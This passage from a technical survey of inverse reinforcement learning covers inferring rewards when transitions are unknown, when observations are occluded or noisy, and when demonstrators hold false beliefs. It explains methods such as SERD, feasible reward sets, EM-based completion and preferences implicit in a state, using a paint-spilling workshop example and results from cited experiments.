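Strong preferences make the problem worse. A teammate who minded spills twice as much would cross the floor about once in 150 trips. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out more generally in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states, so they often contain too little information to estimate the transitions accurately.

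### Sampling instead of modelling

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the transition model to predict the feature totals that its current weights would produce. These totals are averages, and a learner can estimate an average from samples. Boularias, Kober and Peters used this idea in 2011 in relative-entropy IRL. Their method looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the observed feature totals and otherwise stays as close as possible to the behaviour of some baseline policy $b$. Writing $\theta$ for the feature weights, the solution is

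$$p(\tau\mid\theta)\propto\exp\!\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)\prod_t b(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the learner has recordings of another policy $\mu$ acting in the same environment. It can make them stand in for samples from $p$ by weighting each trajectory by its probability under $p$ divided by its probability under $\mu$. Both probabilities contain the same product of transition probabilities, which cancels:

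$$\text{weight}(\tau)\propto\exp\!\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)\prod_t\frac{b(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The learner does not have to specify $T$, but it does need recordings of behaviour other than the expert's, which Herman and colleagues count as a disadvantage of the method. In the workshop, somebody would have to carry open paint over the ridged floor just to provide data. The cancellation also requires the recordings and the demonstrations to come from the same $T$, so a wheeled robot that spills paint twice as often as a person can't substitute recordings of its own trips.

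Like maximum-entropy IRL, relative-entropy IRL also mishandles chance, because the fitted distribution can make a lucky outcome more probable just because it has a high reward. With the two features "used the short route" and "spilled", the fitted distribution multiplies the natural odds of a spill during a crossing by $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the spill penalty. But the recorded crossings end in spills at the natural rate, since the teammate can't control whether a crossing causes a spill. Matching that rate requires $w=0$, and the fit can then account for the detours only by giving the short route a weight of −2. The inferred reward therefore implies that the teammate doesn't mind spills and dislikes saving time, whatever the true penalty is. Later "causal entropy" methods avoid this by letting the reward influence only the actions.

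Recordings of aimless behaviour seldom resemble skilled behaviour, so the few trajectories that do may receive nearly all the weight. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves the samples by repeatedly fitting a reward, training a policy on it, and running that policy to collect new trajectories for the next fit. Adversarial IRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) replaces the fitting step with a classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's, while the policy is trained to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's.

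Both methods need much more access to the environment than relative-entropy IRL does, because the learner must run its own half-trained policies many times, in the real environment or in a simulator. A simulator that reproduces the ridged floor correctly already contains the transition model that the robot lacks.

### Rewards that contain the training environment

A reward learned without a transition model can still depend on the transitions. In adversarial IRL, the classifier gives each step a score $f(s,a)$ and computes the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as

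$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

When the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, which happens when $f(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The learned "reward" is then the logarithm of each action's observed probability, which is again Rawat and Rust's trivial estimate.

For the paint, the score is about −2.1 for the short route and −0.1 for the long one. The difference of −2 depends on the old spill probability of 0.1, so a robot that follows this reward will not adapt when someone waxes the floor.

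Fu and colleagues tried to separate the reward from the transitions by splitting the score into $f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. Here $h$ is meant to capture the reshaping of rewards, and the learner keeps only $g$. They proved that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. The guarantee doesn't cover the paint example because spills happen by chance. A reward that depends only on the state could also still penalise being on the ridged floor.

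A reward inferred from behaviour under one set of transition probabilities is not guaranteed to transfer to another. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner therefore chooses several sets of transitions for the expert to demonstrate under, and looks for a reward that transfers across the whole range.

### Estimating rewards and transitions together

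Two-step estimation does not use the information that the teammate's choices give about the transitions. The teammate knows the transitions and chooses actions accordingly.

Suppose the robot has seen enough crossings of the ridged floor to know that $q=0.1$ there, and has inferred a penalty of 30. Behind the workshop is a ramp that would also save time worth 1, and the teammate uses it about once in 150 trips. One or two crossings are too few to estimate directly how often paint spills on the ramp, but the robot can infer this from how rarely the teammate uses it. The log-odds of using the ramp are about −5 and must equal $1-30q$, so the spill probability there is about 0.2.

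Herman and colleagues turned this idea into a method called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). The probability of a recorded trajectory has three parts: the chance of its starting state, the probability of each choice, and the probability of what the environment did in response. For a data set $D$ of independent trajectories,

$$P(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau\in D}P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

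Taking logarithms gives

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\log T_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Here $\theta$ includes the reward weights and the parameters of the transition model. Standard IRL fixes $T$ and fits only the choice term. The two-step approach first fits $T$ using only the transition term, then fits the reward to the choices. SERD maximises the sum of the two terms.

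The transitions of an action that nobody ever took don't appear in the transition term. They still affect the choice term, because the policy is a softmax over

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)V_\theta(s')$$

To see the effect, change one transition parameter $\theta_i$ slightly:

$$\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}V_\theta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s',a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

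The first sum is the immediate effect of making a good or bad next state more likely. The second adds the effects at later steps. If the person keeps refusing an action that looks attractive, the learner can improve the fit by making that action more likely to lead to less valuable states. Herman and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the correct gradient. Once it has the gradient, the learner adjusts all the parameters, plans again and repeats the process.

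The general formulation gives the agent's beliefs and the real transitions separate parameters. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assume that the two are equal, so they can use both the choices and the observed outcomes to estimate the same parameters.

Joint estimation doesn't remove the basic ambiguity. With data from the ridged floor alone, some penalty will fit the choices whatever spill probability we estimate from the crossings, so SERD gives the same answer as counting first. The ramp helped because the same penalty applied in both places. SERD improves most on counting first when a few reward weights or transition parameters must account for behaviour in many states.

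Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows the ambiguity with a two-state example. An agent in state 1 can take action $a$ or $b$, and once it reaches state 2 it cannot leave. Action $a$ leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. The agent always picks $a$, so the learner never sees what $b$ does. The agent may want to reach state 2, with $b$ less likely to get it there, or it may want to stay in state 1, with $b$ even more likely to make it leave.

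Herman ran the methods on 5,000 sets of demonstrations. Standard IRL, using an initial guess that $b$ leads to each state half the time, returned the first explanation. SERD returned either explanation, depending on where the search started. Herman regards this as an advantage because a person who knows how $b$ works can pick the right one. This helps only if someone runs the search several times, because a single run returns one preference with no indication that another run could return the opposite one.

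### A map and a crowded hallway

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a satellite photograph, which they divided into a grid (20 by 20 in Herman's thesis). A simulated agent had to reach a goal and preferred bright squares, such as roads. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest. The learner had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters from demonstrations, then predict behaviour on a second photograph.

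SERD predicted the agent's behaviour better than relative-entropy IRL and a causal-entropy method that used the counted transitions. In the thesis, its advantage was statistically significant with more than 3 demonstrations on the first map and more than 12 on the second. Its transition estimates were also closer to the true probabilities.

The comparison favoured SERD in two ways. The simulated agent followed the same type of softmax policy that SERD assumed. Herman and colleagues also had no real recordings of other behaviour for relative-entropy IRL, so they generated some from the estimated transitions and an estimated policy.

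The robot experiment in Herman's thesis was a harder test because people gave the demonstrations, steering a simulated robot through a hallway full of simulated pedestrians who kept to the right. The shortest path ran diagonally through the crowd, but everyone guided the robot along the right-hand side until it could cross at an intersection. Herman used up to 20 demonstrations for training, 10 for testing, and 10 more from a different starting point. The robot's progress depended on whether it moved with the crowd, against it or across it, so the learner had to estimate a separate set of transitions for each case and for standing still.

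SERD again predicted the held-out demonstrations best from both starting points. When the learned policies controlled the robot, all the methods reached the goal in similar times, with SERD a little faster, though some runs failed to arrive within the seven-minute limit. The methods differed most clearly in predicting how long the trip would take, and only SERD's forecasts, of the three, closely matched the simulated arrival times. Herman notes that causal-entropy IRL also estimated the reward accurately, and concludes that SERD is most useful when the task also needs a good transition model.

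In the hallway experiment, keeping SERD's transition model closer to the counted transitions always improved that model, but it did not always improve the predictions of what people would do. Herman suggests that people may not fully follow the assumed softmax. If so, SERD was wrongly attributing some of their deviations from it to the crowd. A similar problem occurred on the satellite map with a version of SERD that used a different policy model. It matched the demonstrations by distorting the rarely observed forest transitions, and it transferred poorly until Herman added priors to constrain them.

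### Estimating values without transitions

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, had earlier tried to do without the transition model by using only demonstrations. Their first method uses the fact that the value of a step should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the next step. If rewards and values are both weighted sums of features, the pairs of successive steps in the demonstrations yield a fixed matrix that converts reward weights into value weights. The learner can then search for the reward weights that make the observed choices most likely. This search cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum, whereas SERD can. Their second method skips the reward and fits the values directly.

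They compared the two methods with several that knew the transition probabilities. In blackjack, with 201 states, both matched the optimal policy and outperformed all the others. On a 32-by-32 grid where 30% of moves did not go as intended, the second method was slightly ahead when there were few demonstrations. In noughts and crosses, the learned policies even did better than the demonstrator against a random opponent.

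Knowing the transitions can still be useful. Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their methods did well because the search always finds the best answer, which the competing methods couldn't guarantee. They also tested each policy in the environment that had produced the demonstrations. The values from the second method depend on that environment's transitions, and turning them into a reward would require the transition model. SERD keeps separate estimates of the reward and the transitions, so a learner can reuse the reward when the transitions change.

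### Keeping every compatible reward

A learner can return the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward function. This set contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the idea to Ng and Russell, who introduced it implicitly in 2000.

The set has an explicit form, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. A reward function is feasible exactly when one can write it as

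$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}T_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1[\text{the agent never takes } a]$$

where $h$ is the step, $V$ is any function that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is any function that is never negative. The terms with $V$ are the familiar reshaping of rewards. $A$ is how much worse an avoided action is than the one the agent takes. The transitions enter through the sum, so a learner that doesn't know where an avoided action leads can't tell which rewards belong in the set.

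If a different teammate always makes the best choice and never crosses the ridged floor, the short route must be worth no more than the long one, so $1-qw\le 0$ and the penalty $w$ is at least $1/q$. If the robot is unsure about $q$, it can report two sets of penalties, those that fit at least one possible value of $q$ and those that fit every possible value.

| What the robot knows about $q$ | Penalties that fit some possible $q$ | Penalties that fit every possible $q$ |
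|---|---|---|
| It is 0.1 | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| It is between 0.05 and 0.2 | 5 or more | 20 or more |
| Nothing | 1 or more | None |

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) define these two sets for any MDP. They study a learner that can use only existing recordings. If the recordings leave out some actions, the learner can't determine the true feasible set, even with unlimited data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the two sets are the tightest limits it can learn, one contained in the true set and the other containing it. They also give a fast test of whether a given reward function belongs to either set.

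The inner set is safer to use, but it can be uninformative. If the robot knows nothing about $q$, it can be sure that a reward makes the expert's policy optimal only if that reward penalises the short route itself by at least 1. Lazzati and colleagues mention the general version of such a reward, which gives 0 for whatever the expert does and −1 for everything else. This reward always makes the expert's policy optimal because it merely restates that policy.

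### How much data a feasible set needs

Metelli and colleagues proved that a small error in the transitions changes the feasible set only slightly. They define the distance between two sets as the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the learner knows the policy, this distance is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities of any action, multiplied by the number of steps left. With 10 steps left and a total error of 0.01, the bound is 0.18.

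This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error in the transitions can ruin the inferred reward. Metelli and colleagues guarantee that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one, but a learner that picks a single member of the set may not pick that one. Two rewards can also be numerically close and still favour opposite actions, if the reward differences that drive behaviour are small.

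The guarantee also fails when the learner restricts the form of the reward. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability 0.51 and a bad state otherwise, another gives an even chance of each, and the agent picks the first. If the learner estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 and assumes that rewards depend only on the state, it has to conclude that the agent prefers the bad state or is indifferent. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated reward sets stay far apart however small the error is. This is a problem because restricting rewards to states is a popular way to reduce ambiguity and was part of the adversarial fix above.

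They also worked out how many samples the learner needs if it may query any state and action at will, seeing each time what happens next and what the expert would do. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples in the worst case grows as

$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+|S|\Big)$$

or with $H^2$ if the transitions are the same at every step. No method can do better in the worst case, and sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The extra $|S|$ comes from having to be right about every reward in the set at once. This requires the whole distribution over next states, where a single reward would need only one average.

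The lower bound is about 64,000 samples for the seven-by-seven grid with four actions, a 12-step task, unchanging transition probabilities, an error of 0.1 and 97% confidence. This bound is for the hardest environment of this size, and a typical one may need far fewer samples.

A robot in a workshop can't place the teammate in any state it likes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced AceIRL, which explores by acting in the environment. According to Metelli and colleagues, the number of samples it needs grows as $H^5|S||A|/\epsilon^2$, for a weaker guarantee that compares particular rewards instead of whole sets of rewards.

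Recordings are easier to obtain, but the learner cannot choose what they contain. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gave the first efficient method with guarantees for this setting, and extended its results to using the learned rewards in a different environment. The method is pessimistic, meaning it rates options low when it has little data on them. Lazzati and colleagues object that its guarantee requires recordings that either cover everything reachable or come from a policy close to the expert's.

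Their own analysis separates demonstrations by the expert from recordings of more varied behaviour. The learner needs only enough demonstrations to see every state the expert visits, and this number doesn't depend on the target accuracy. Accuracy depends on the varied recordings, and the bound on how many the learner needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Watching the teammate for longer therefore can't replace seeing a few people cross the ridged floor. A pessimistic version of the method needs more data, but with high probability its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them.

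### Teams without a perfect demonstrator

Feasible sets are normally derived by assuming that the agent is optimal, which can distort the inferred preferences. The original teammate crosses the ridged floor on 12% of trips. If we assumed that its every choice was optimal, we would have to conclude that both routes were equally good. With $q=0.1$, we would then infer a penalty of exactly 10, but the actual penalty is 30.

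Adding less skilled demonstrators to the data can shrink the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that estimating this smaller set is statistically harder than estimating the set from a single expert, and its analysis still needs one optimal agent. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Someone sets an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of optimal, and the learner keeps the rewards consistent with every limit.

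The teammate's average shortfall per trip is about 0.24, because 12% of trips use a route that is worse by 2. If the robot knows that $q=0.1$ and someone declares a limit of 0.24, the penalty can be anywhere from about 7 to 30. If a colleague with the same preferences always takes the long route, with a declared limit of 0.1, the colleague's choices rule out penalties below 9.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and strictly shrinks it if the demonstrator visits new states and actions and has a small enough declared limit. They also give two conditions, either of which ensures that the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small declared limit. The second is that the demonstrators are varied enough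 that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own set of rewards becomes arbitrarily small.

This depends on the declared limits being true. If someone overrates a teammate, the learner may discard the correct reward. The constraints also contain the transition model, so the learner still needs to know what actions do, even though it no longer needs a perfect demonstrator. If the robot knows only that $q$ is between 0.05 and 0.2, the penalties that fit both people range from 4.5 to 60.

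## Inferring preferences when parts of the behaviour are unseen

So far the robot has had a complete and accurate record of its teammate's actions. In this section it misses some steps, misreads others, or sees only the result of an action, while the teammate still sees everything.

### Why the learner can't ignore the gaps

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "occlusion" to mean that the learner sees some states fully and others not at all. Bogert (2016) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* that a robot's sensors tend to miss the same places every time. The learner therefore can't discard the incomplete records and lose only some precision, as it could if the gaps were random.

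Suppose the robot's camera covers the ridged floor, but a stack of pallets hides most of the long route. In 100 trips, the teammate crosses the floor 12 times and takes the long route 88 times. The robot sees all 12 crossings but only 4 of the long trips. If it discards the other 84 trips, it estimates the log-odds of the short route as $\log(12/4)=1.1$ instead of −2. With $q=0.1$, the equation $1-qw=1.1$ then gives a spill penalty of −1, when the true penalty is 30. The robot wrongly infers that the teammate mildly enjoys spills.

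Deleting the hidden places from the model is no better, since the agent may have gone there for a reason. Bogert simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a grid towards a safe square while avoiding a dangerous one. When trees hid the column containing both squares, the drone's observations never included the fugitive reaching either one, so maximum-entropy IRL could not learn that they mattered, and its error rose sharply.

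A simple repair keeps the hidden places in the model but compares predicted and observed feature totals only where the learner can see. In the workshop, the robot would look for a penalty that predicts 12 floor crossings in 100 trips. This gives the right answer as long as the robot knows there were 100 trips. The repair worked well in the fugitive test, but it requires the hidden area to stay the same in every recording, so it doesn't work with a moving drone. Several rewards may also fit the visible part equally well but imply different behaviour in the hidden part.

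### Filling in the hidden steps

Bogert's other remedy uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models to incomplete data. Here $Y$ is the visible part of a trajectory and $Z$ is one possible way of completing it. The learner starts with a random guess $\theta$ at the reward weights and alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, it works out how probable each completion is under its current guess, and averages the feature totals over all of them:

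$$\hat f^{(i)}=\sum_{Y}\tilde P(Y)\sum_{Z}P(Z\mid Y;\theta^{(i)})\,f(Y,Z)$$

Here $\tilde P(Y)$ is the share of recordings that match $Y$, and $f(Y,Z)$ is the feature total of the completed trajectory. A completion gets a high probability if the transition model allows its moves and the current reward makes them attractive. In the maximisation step, the learner treats $\hat f^{(i)}$ as observed and runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to obtain new weights $\theta^{(i+1)}$. It repeats both steps until the weights converge.

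The same procedure works when the learner sees states but not actions. Suppose a teammate can put a tub down gently or firmly, and the robot can't see the force. It knows that gentle placements are slow 80% of the time and firm ones 20% of the time, and it observes that 68% of all placements are slow. It starts by guessing that half are gentle. Under that guess, a slow placement is gentle with probability 0.8 and a fast one with probability 0.2, so the expected share of gentle placements is $0.68\times0.8+0.32\times0.2$, or 61%. Repeating the calculation with 61% gives 68%, then 72%, and eventually 80%. For a softmax teammate with $\beta=1$, this means the reward for a gentle placement is $\log(80/20)=1.4$ higher than for a firm one. If the robot had labelled every slow placement gentle and every fast one firm, it would have estimated about half that difference.

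All the information here comes from the timing. If gentle and firm placements took equally long, the robot's initial guess of 50% would never change, and neither would any other initial guess, because filling in an unseen step adds no evidence about it.

Bogert tested the method on a similar problem. A person sorted balls into two bins, handling soft clay balls gently because they stood for ripe fruit. Motion capture recorded the hand's position but not its grip. A robot arm then sorted 24 balls, half of them soft, using the reward each method had learned. With EM it damaged none and dropped one, as it did when Bogert supplied the true grips. With maximum-entropy IRL it damaged 11, and with the simple repair it damaged 5 and dropped 3.

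The learner had some help, because Bogert built the timing model using the true grips. The learned weights were also less accurate than the sorting suggests. With the true grips, gentle handling had a weight of about 0.5 for both kinds of soft ball. EM gave it 0.37 for the red ones and only 0.01 for the green ones, which was just enough to make the arm treat them gently.

EM can converge to a poor solution, so Bogert recommends restarting it from several initial guesses and keeping the solution with the highest entropy. The number of possible completions also grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With 10 hidden locations and 4 actions, a gap of five steps has $40^5$, or about 100 million, completions. For long gaps, the learner has to sample plausible completions instead of listing them all.

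### Slipping past a patrol

In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*, Bogert and Doshi (2015) study a setting where two robots patrol the corridors of an office building. A third robot, the learner, watches from a room where it can see only part of their route. It has to infer the patrollers' rewards, use them to predict where the patrollers will be, and reach a goal without coming close to a patroller that is facing it.

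In the smaller of Bogert's maps, each patroller's reward has weights for moving and for turning round at particular places. The learner may never see a patroller turn, but the time the patroller takes to reappear depends on where it turned. When patrollers meet in a narrow corridor, one stops while the other edges past. A learner that ignores these encounters will treat the pauses as something the patrollers want. Bogert therefore models each encounter as a small game with several possible solutions and gives more weight to the solutions that best explain the observations. This significantly improved the learner's predictions of the patrollers' actions.

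The learner also needs to know how reliably the patrollers move. Bogert and Doshi assume that it knows the intended result $\psi(s,a)$ of every action, such as moving one cell forward, but not how often the action succeeds. Joint estimation would fit these success rates together with the reward. Here the learner estimates them first, from the movements it can see, and has to extend them to corridors it can't see. To do so, it treats success as the joint working of several components:

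$$T(\psi(s,a)\mid s,a)\approx\prod_{c\in C(s,a)}p_c$$

where $C(s,a)$ lists the components that the action uses and $p_c$ is the probability that component $c$ works. There are four components: the left wheel, the right wheel, navigation and the floor's grip. Moving forward uses all of them. A left turn does not use the left wheel, and a right turn does not use the right wheel.

Suppose the learner sees forward moves succeed 60% of the time and left turns 80% of the time. The two moves use the same components, except that forward moves also need the left wheel. That wheel must therefore work with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$, in the hidden corridors as well as the visible ones. The other three components have a joint success rate of 0.8. A right turn uses the left wheel and two of those three, so even if the learner has never seen one, it must succeed between 60% and 75% of the time. Bogert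 and Doshi choose a value in this range by picking the component probabilities with the highest total entropy. This spreads the unexplained failures evenly across the three components, so each works with probability of about 0.93 and the right turn succeeds about 65% of the time.

The method depends on someone having listed the right components and on those components failing independently. If no visible action uses a component, the learner can only put an upper limit on how often actions that use it succeed. The learner also needs to know what happens after a failure. Bogert compared several possibilities for the patroller, and staying in place always fitted the data best.

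Bogert ran the experiment on physical robots, and in some runs one patroller had a damaged left wheel. The table shows how often the learner reached its goal unseen. One baseline assumed that every action succeeds 90% of the time, and the other ignored the patrollers and set off at a random moment.

| Method | One patroller damaged | Neither damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Learned success rates | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
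| Success rate fixed at 90% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Random departure | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Learning the success rates led to one more successful run out of ten in each condition, which could easily be luck. Even the random method did better against a damaged patroller.

The simulations are better evidence. Learning the success rates again worked better than fixing them in advance, and the learner correctly identified the damaged wheel. Bogert also tried a standard method that uses EM to estimate every transition separately, without shared components. With part of the route hidden, this method never produced a usable plan before time ran out, while the other methods ran out of time in fewer than 4% of runs.

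### When the record is wrong

Noise in the record can look like indifference. Suppose the robot's camera covers both routes but confuses them on 30% of trips. The teammate takes the short route on 12% of trips, but the robot records the short route on $0.12\times0.7+0.88\times0.3$, or 35%, of them. If the robot treats the record as accurate, it infers a spill penalty of 16 instead of 30.

A robot that knows the error rate can correct for it. But if it wrongly assumes the camera is wrong on 25% of trips, it will infer a penalty of 24, and more trips won't fix the mistake. A second sensor can help distinguish the possibilities. In a patrol experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), the learner combined a range sensor with a microphone that picked up the sound of the patroller moving.

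Suresh (2024), in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handles noise and occlusion together. The learner has an observation model $O(o\mid s,a)$, the probability of recording $o$ when the person is really in state $s$ and takes action $a$. It scores a reward by summing over every trajectory $\tau$ that could lie behind the record:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,O(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

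For a hidden step, the $O$ term drops out. The learner multiplies this score by a prior over rewards and searches directly for the most probable reward, instead of alternating between two steps as EM does.

Suresh tested the method with a robot that learned to sort onions by watching a person. The person inspected each onion, put blemished ones in a bin and returned good ones to a conveyor belt. The vision system was wrong about 30% of the time, and people walking past sometimes blocked the camera. After 12 demonstrations, the robot sorted 50 imitation onions. It binned 23 of 30 blemished onions and wrongly binned 2 good ones. Suresh also extended EM to use the same observation model. With the reward learned by EM, the robot binned 16 of 25 blemished onions and wrongly binned 10 good ones. The difference between 41 and 31 correct decisions is sizeable, although the robot sorted only one batch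 with each method and the batches were different. Suresh's method also learned more than ten times faster than EM on this task.

Once the robot works beside the person, it has to act with only a partial view. Suresh's next method learns from recordings of two people sorting onions together, with a camera on each. Training uses both people's states but produces a separate policy for each worker, which needs only that worker's own state. A competing method needed the state of the whole team, which the robot had to guess. In one trial, the robot expected its partner to throw away a blemished onion. The partner judged it good and put it back on the conveyor just as the robot was putting down its own onion, and the two got in each other's way.

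All these methods need to know which steps are missing. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, consider this requirement realistic because a blocked camera frame is easy to detect. It is harder to notice that a supervisor is telling the teammate through an earpiece which floor is wet. For missing information of this kind, *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one hidden variable to each trajectory to represent everything relevant that the record lacks. It estimates how much the missing information could matter, but doesn't try to reconstruct it. If it could matter a lot, the remedy is to collect better data or treat the conclusions with caution.

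### Inferring preferences from a single state

In the most extreme case, the learner sees no behaviour at all. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that arrives in a room where a person has been living. It sees only the room's current state $s_0$, but that state is partly the result of what the person wanted. They score a reward by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

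$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}P(s_{-n})\prod_{t=-n}^{-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The learner then adjusts the reward weights to make the observed state more probable.

Someone who doesn't care about a vase in the middle of a room might knock it over on half of their crossings, and someone who does care might knock it over on 1%. After ten crossings, the vase would be intact with probability 0.001 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so an intact vase is about 900 times as likely if the person cares. After one crossing, it would be only twice as likely. If the vase stood in a corner that nobody passes, we couldn't infer from its condition whether the person cares about it.

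Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated rooms. Their robot learned to avoid a vase near the person's usual path, even though its only instruction was to reach a door. It broke another vase far from any route the person would sensibly have taken. When the robot was uncertain where the person had started, it considered more possible routes, some of which passed the second vase, and it avoided that vase too.

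The method can also infer tasks. The robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that the person wanted apples picked, and carried on picking them. This inference depends on how long the robot thinks the person has been there. Two apples suggest that the person wants apples if they were collected in a few minutes, but that the person hardly cares if collecting them took a long time. Overestimating the time did less harm when the robot was learning what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that somebody was careful.

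The inference needs the transition model because the robot has to separate what the person did from what would have happened anyway. If the robot wrongly believed that vases can't break, it could infer nothing from an intact vase. One of the rooms has a toy train that runs by itself. Shah and colleagues' robot knew this, so it did not infer that the person wanted the train in any particular place. A simpler robot, which tried to keep everything as it had found it, broke the train to stop it moving. Shah and colleagues assumed that their robot already knew how trains and vases behave, because it can't learn this from one snapshot. They also chose the features by hand.

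Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, made the method practical for problems with too many possible pasts to list. They trained one neural network to predict the previous action from the current state, and another to predict the previous state from that action and the current state. The learner uses both networks to simulate backwards from $s_0$, then simulates forwards from the resulting starting point using its current reward estimate. It adjusts that estimate using the difference between the feature totals of the two simulations. For example, if the current estimate rewards broken vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase, but the backward one must end at $s_0$ with the vase intact, so the learner lowers the reward for broken vases.

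This version also learns its own features. In some cases it reproduced a skill, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, from a single state, although that state included the speed of every joint. The learner still needs to know the dynamics, but in the form of a simulator instead of a table of transition probabilities. It uses the simulator to train the networks and to run the forward simulations.

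Even a perfect simulator of the room might not be enough to infer a person's preferences. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. To tell that Bob would prefer a tidy room, a robot would have to know what else he had to do that week.

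## When the observed agent is wrong about what actions do

The methods for unknown transitions and hidden steps rely on the observed person knowing what their own actions do. When the person is wrong, a learner with a perfect model of the environment and a complete record of the behaviour can still infer the opposite of what the person wants.

Suppose the workshop has a hoist with two buttons, A and B. The teammate wants a load at the top and values that at $w=2.5$ more than having it at the bottom. The teammate believes that A raises the load with probability $p_H=0.9$ and otherwise lowers it, and that B does the opposite. For a softmax teammate with $\beta=1$,

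$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=(2p_H-1)\,w=2$$

so the teammate presses A 88% of the time. The robot knows the true probability $p$ that A raises the load. If it assumes that the teammate knows this too, it infers

$$\hat w=\frac{2p_H-1}{2p-1}\,w$$

Suppose an electrician has crossed the wires, so that $p=0.1$. The robot infers $\hat w=-2.5$ and concludes that the teammate wants the load at the bottom exactly as much as they really want it at the top. Watching more presses makes the robot more confident in this mistake. If the buttons barely affected where the load went, with $p=0.4$, the robot would infer −10, because only a very strong preference for the bottom could explain why the teammate presses a nearly useless button so persistently.

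A teammate who watched the load would soon notice the fault. False beliefs last longer when results come late or too fast to follow, or when the beliefs are about what someone else can do. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, describes a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain will damage the robot prefers it to stay under cover on wet days. The robot may conclude that covered paths are valuable in themselves and keep taking detours through them in sunshine.

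### Fitting beliefs to tasks with known goals

The robot can learn only the product $(2p_H-1)w$ from the teammate's choices, so it can work out the belief if it already knows the preference. Suppose a supervisor has asked for loads at the top, and the robot knows that this is worth 2.5 to the teammate. It then infers $p_H=0.9$ from the 88%. When the teammate later keeps pressing B for some purpose of their own, the robot can tell that they want the load at the bottom.

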